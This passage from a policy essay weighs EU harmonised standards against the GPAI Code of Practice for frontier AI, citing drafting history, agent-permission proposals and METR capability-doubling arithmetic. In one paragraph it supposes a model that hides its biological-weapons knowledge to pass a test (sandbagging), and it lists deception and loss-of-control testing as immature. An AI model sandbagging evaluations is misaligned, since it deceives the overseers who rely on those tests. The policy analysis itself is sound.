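The Code was drafted very differently from a harmonised standard. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the writing, and they spent nine months on the safety chapter, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The three chairs were Matthias Samwald, Marietje Schaake and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and one of the best-known researchers warning about its dangers. According to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the Code as a whole, including model developers, safety experts, academics, member states and civil society groups. Partnership on AI took part itself, so it has an interest in praising the result.

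This arrangement put a few specialists in charge of the text. JTC 21's national bodies give a standard broader formal approval, but the people they appoint may never have tested a model for dangerous capabilities.

SaferAI is the clearest example of a frontier-safety organisation in JTC 21. Gealy and his co-authors made several proposals for agents that a standard could use:

- Providers should limit what an agent may do with controls outside the AI model. An email assistant that should only draft messages would have no permission to send them, whatever the model decided. An assessor could easily test this.
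- Providers should keep a full list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects.
- If a high-risk agent's behaviour changes over time in ways the provider cannot trace, the provider should accept that the agent doesn't currently meet the Act's requirements.

It is hard to tell whether the leading AI laboratories send their own staff to JTC 21, because there is no public list of participants' employers. The laboratories have a more direct channel for the Code, since companies that have signed it meet the AI Office in a taskforce. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that at the July meeting the AI Office presented ways of studying how people use a model after release, to help assess systemic risk.

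The Commission also has a Scientific Panel of independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, with Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Uuk reports that both took part in the November meeting of the Act's Advisory Forum. There, the AI Office reviewed developments in AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The EU therefore has access to people who understand frontier risks, but most of them seem to be involved with the Code rather than with the committee that writes harmonised standards.

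### The case for a standard now

The most obvious reason to start drafting a standard is legal certainty. As the AI Office begins to enforce the rules, a cited standard would give providers a presumption of conformity, which the Code can't. Drafting takes years, so waiting for the science to settle would delay the standard further.

A standard could also make the AI Office less dependent on companies' own definitions. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers still partly decide what counts as compliance and frontier safety. If one company ended its biology tests after a week and another after a month, the AI Office would have no agreed rule for comparing their tests.

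The Code also needs interpretation, which is already happening outside any standards committee. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report gives companies a useful, detailed checklist and priorities. National standards bodies did not vote on this guidance, although they would vote on similar detail in a harmonised standard.

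### The case that the science is too young

Standards record methods that experts broadly agree work, but there is little such agreement for frontier models. Even Samwald and colleagues call finding the best ways to make these models safe "an evolving challenge".

The European Commission's request uses "state of the art" to mean accepted good practice, while the Code uses it to mean the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. If the Commission applied its usual definition to a standard for frontier models, a company could follow established practice and get the presumption of conformity while doing less than the Code now requires.

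A weak test would also do more damage in a standard than in a company's own policy. In the example of the model that hides its knowledge of biological weapons, the provider would have a presumption of conformity, and the AI Office would have to prove that the model was dangerous despite passing the test. Under the Code, the AI Office can simply ask why the provider did not check for sandbagging.

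Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let companies rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published". Read literally, this wording could end the Code's role as soon as CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, before the Commission has cited it. Lawmakers probably meant a cited standard. They also did not specify what happens if a standard covers only some of the duties.

JTC 21 is already short of experts, and it would struggle to find people for this work because specialists in testing frontier models are much rarer than specialists in quality management.

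### The speed problem in numbers

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It records how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

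The number of doublings is the number of months divided by 3.6. Six years (72 months) gives 20 doublings, and four years gives about 13. The table compares these periods with the shorter ones in the Code.

| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest gap between reports on a company's most capable models, in most cases | 6 | 1.7 | 3 times |
| Writing the Code's safety chapter | 9 | 2.5 | 6 times |
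| Longest gap between reviews of a company's framework | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| A harmonised standard, at the pace the Commission proposes | 48 | 13.3 | About 10,000 times |
| A harmonised standard, at the current average pace | 72 | 20 | About 1 million times |

Even the proposed four years would be far too long for a standard that depended on what models can do today. A test that was difficult when drafting began might be useless to assessors by the time the Commission cited it. The Code's shorter cycles suit the pace of model development much better, though a tenfold change between two yearly reviews is still large.

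The larger numbers are not a forecast. The best public models can now complete METR tasks that would take a person up to 27 hours, and they succeed about half the time. Twenty more doublings would bring that to 28 million hours, or about 14,000 years of full-time work for one person. The measure would stop making sense long before then, because nobody could time a person on such a task, and the rate of progress may also change. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a model that succeeds only half the time is far from reliable.

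Task length also measures capability rather than danger, so a model that can work for ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as risky, and safeguards may improve too. Rules also become outdated at different speeds. A standard that listed 100 biology questions could be obsolete within months, while a rule that companies must report serious incidents within a set number of days could last for decades.

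Some evidence suggests that drafts are already falling behind. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that major surveys of attacks on agents came out too late for JTC 21's cybersecurity draft, and that the January 2026 working documents did not reflect them. The working group was rewriting that draft at the time, so it may have caught up since.

### Standards for process and reporting

It would make sense to write standards for the stable parts of the Code first and leave the rest for later. The table suggests which parts belong in each group.

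| Subject | Ready for a standard? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident reports | Yes | The Code already lists what to report and sets first deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Security of unreleased models | Mostly | Encryption, access controls and staff checks are established practice |
| Responsibility for risk | Mostly | Other safety-critical industries have similar arrangements |
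| Reports on model tests | Yes, for the format | Companies can describe how they ran and scored a test, whatever the test is |
| Tests for deception and loss of control | No | Researchers are still developing reliable methods |
| Acceptable levels of systemic risk | No | This is partly a value judgement, and the evidence is thin |

Companies that sign the Code must already give the AI Office at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and explain how they tried to bring out the model's full abilities. A common format for reporting this information would be particularly useful because the AI Office could compare models much more easily, and the format would still work if the tests changed every few months.

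Martino Lena proposes a less binding measure, a public taxonomy of the choices behind a company's safety claims. Companies would disclose, for example, what they mean by "safe", what counts as a conclusive test and when they stop testing, but would still make these choices themselves. If one company reported that it stopped because three rounds of testing had found nothing new, and another that it stopped because it had reached its launch date, the AI Office would know to question the second company first.

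A company could follow a process or reporting standard perfectly and still release a dangerous model. This is a serious objection if the presumption of conformity extends beyond the procedures. The drafters could limit the presumption by stating in Annex Z that the standard covers incident reporting, for instance, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO and IEC could start on standards for frontier model risks without waiting for the Commission. Samwald and colleagues accept that companies may be able to rely on international standards where these cover what the Code requires. International standards would give no presumption of conformity, but they could give JTC 21 a tested starting point if the Commission later requested harmonised standards.

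The Commission should probably request standards only for incident reports, security and the format of test results, and leave the tests themselves to the Code. It should first establish that companies could keep using the Code for everything the new standards left out. Otherwise, even a modest standard on paperwork could make it unclear whether companies can still rely on the Code, which is the only document that deals directly with loss of control.
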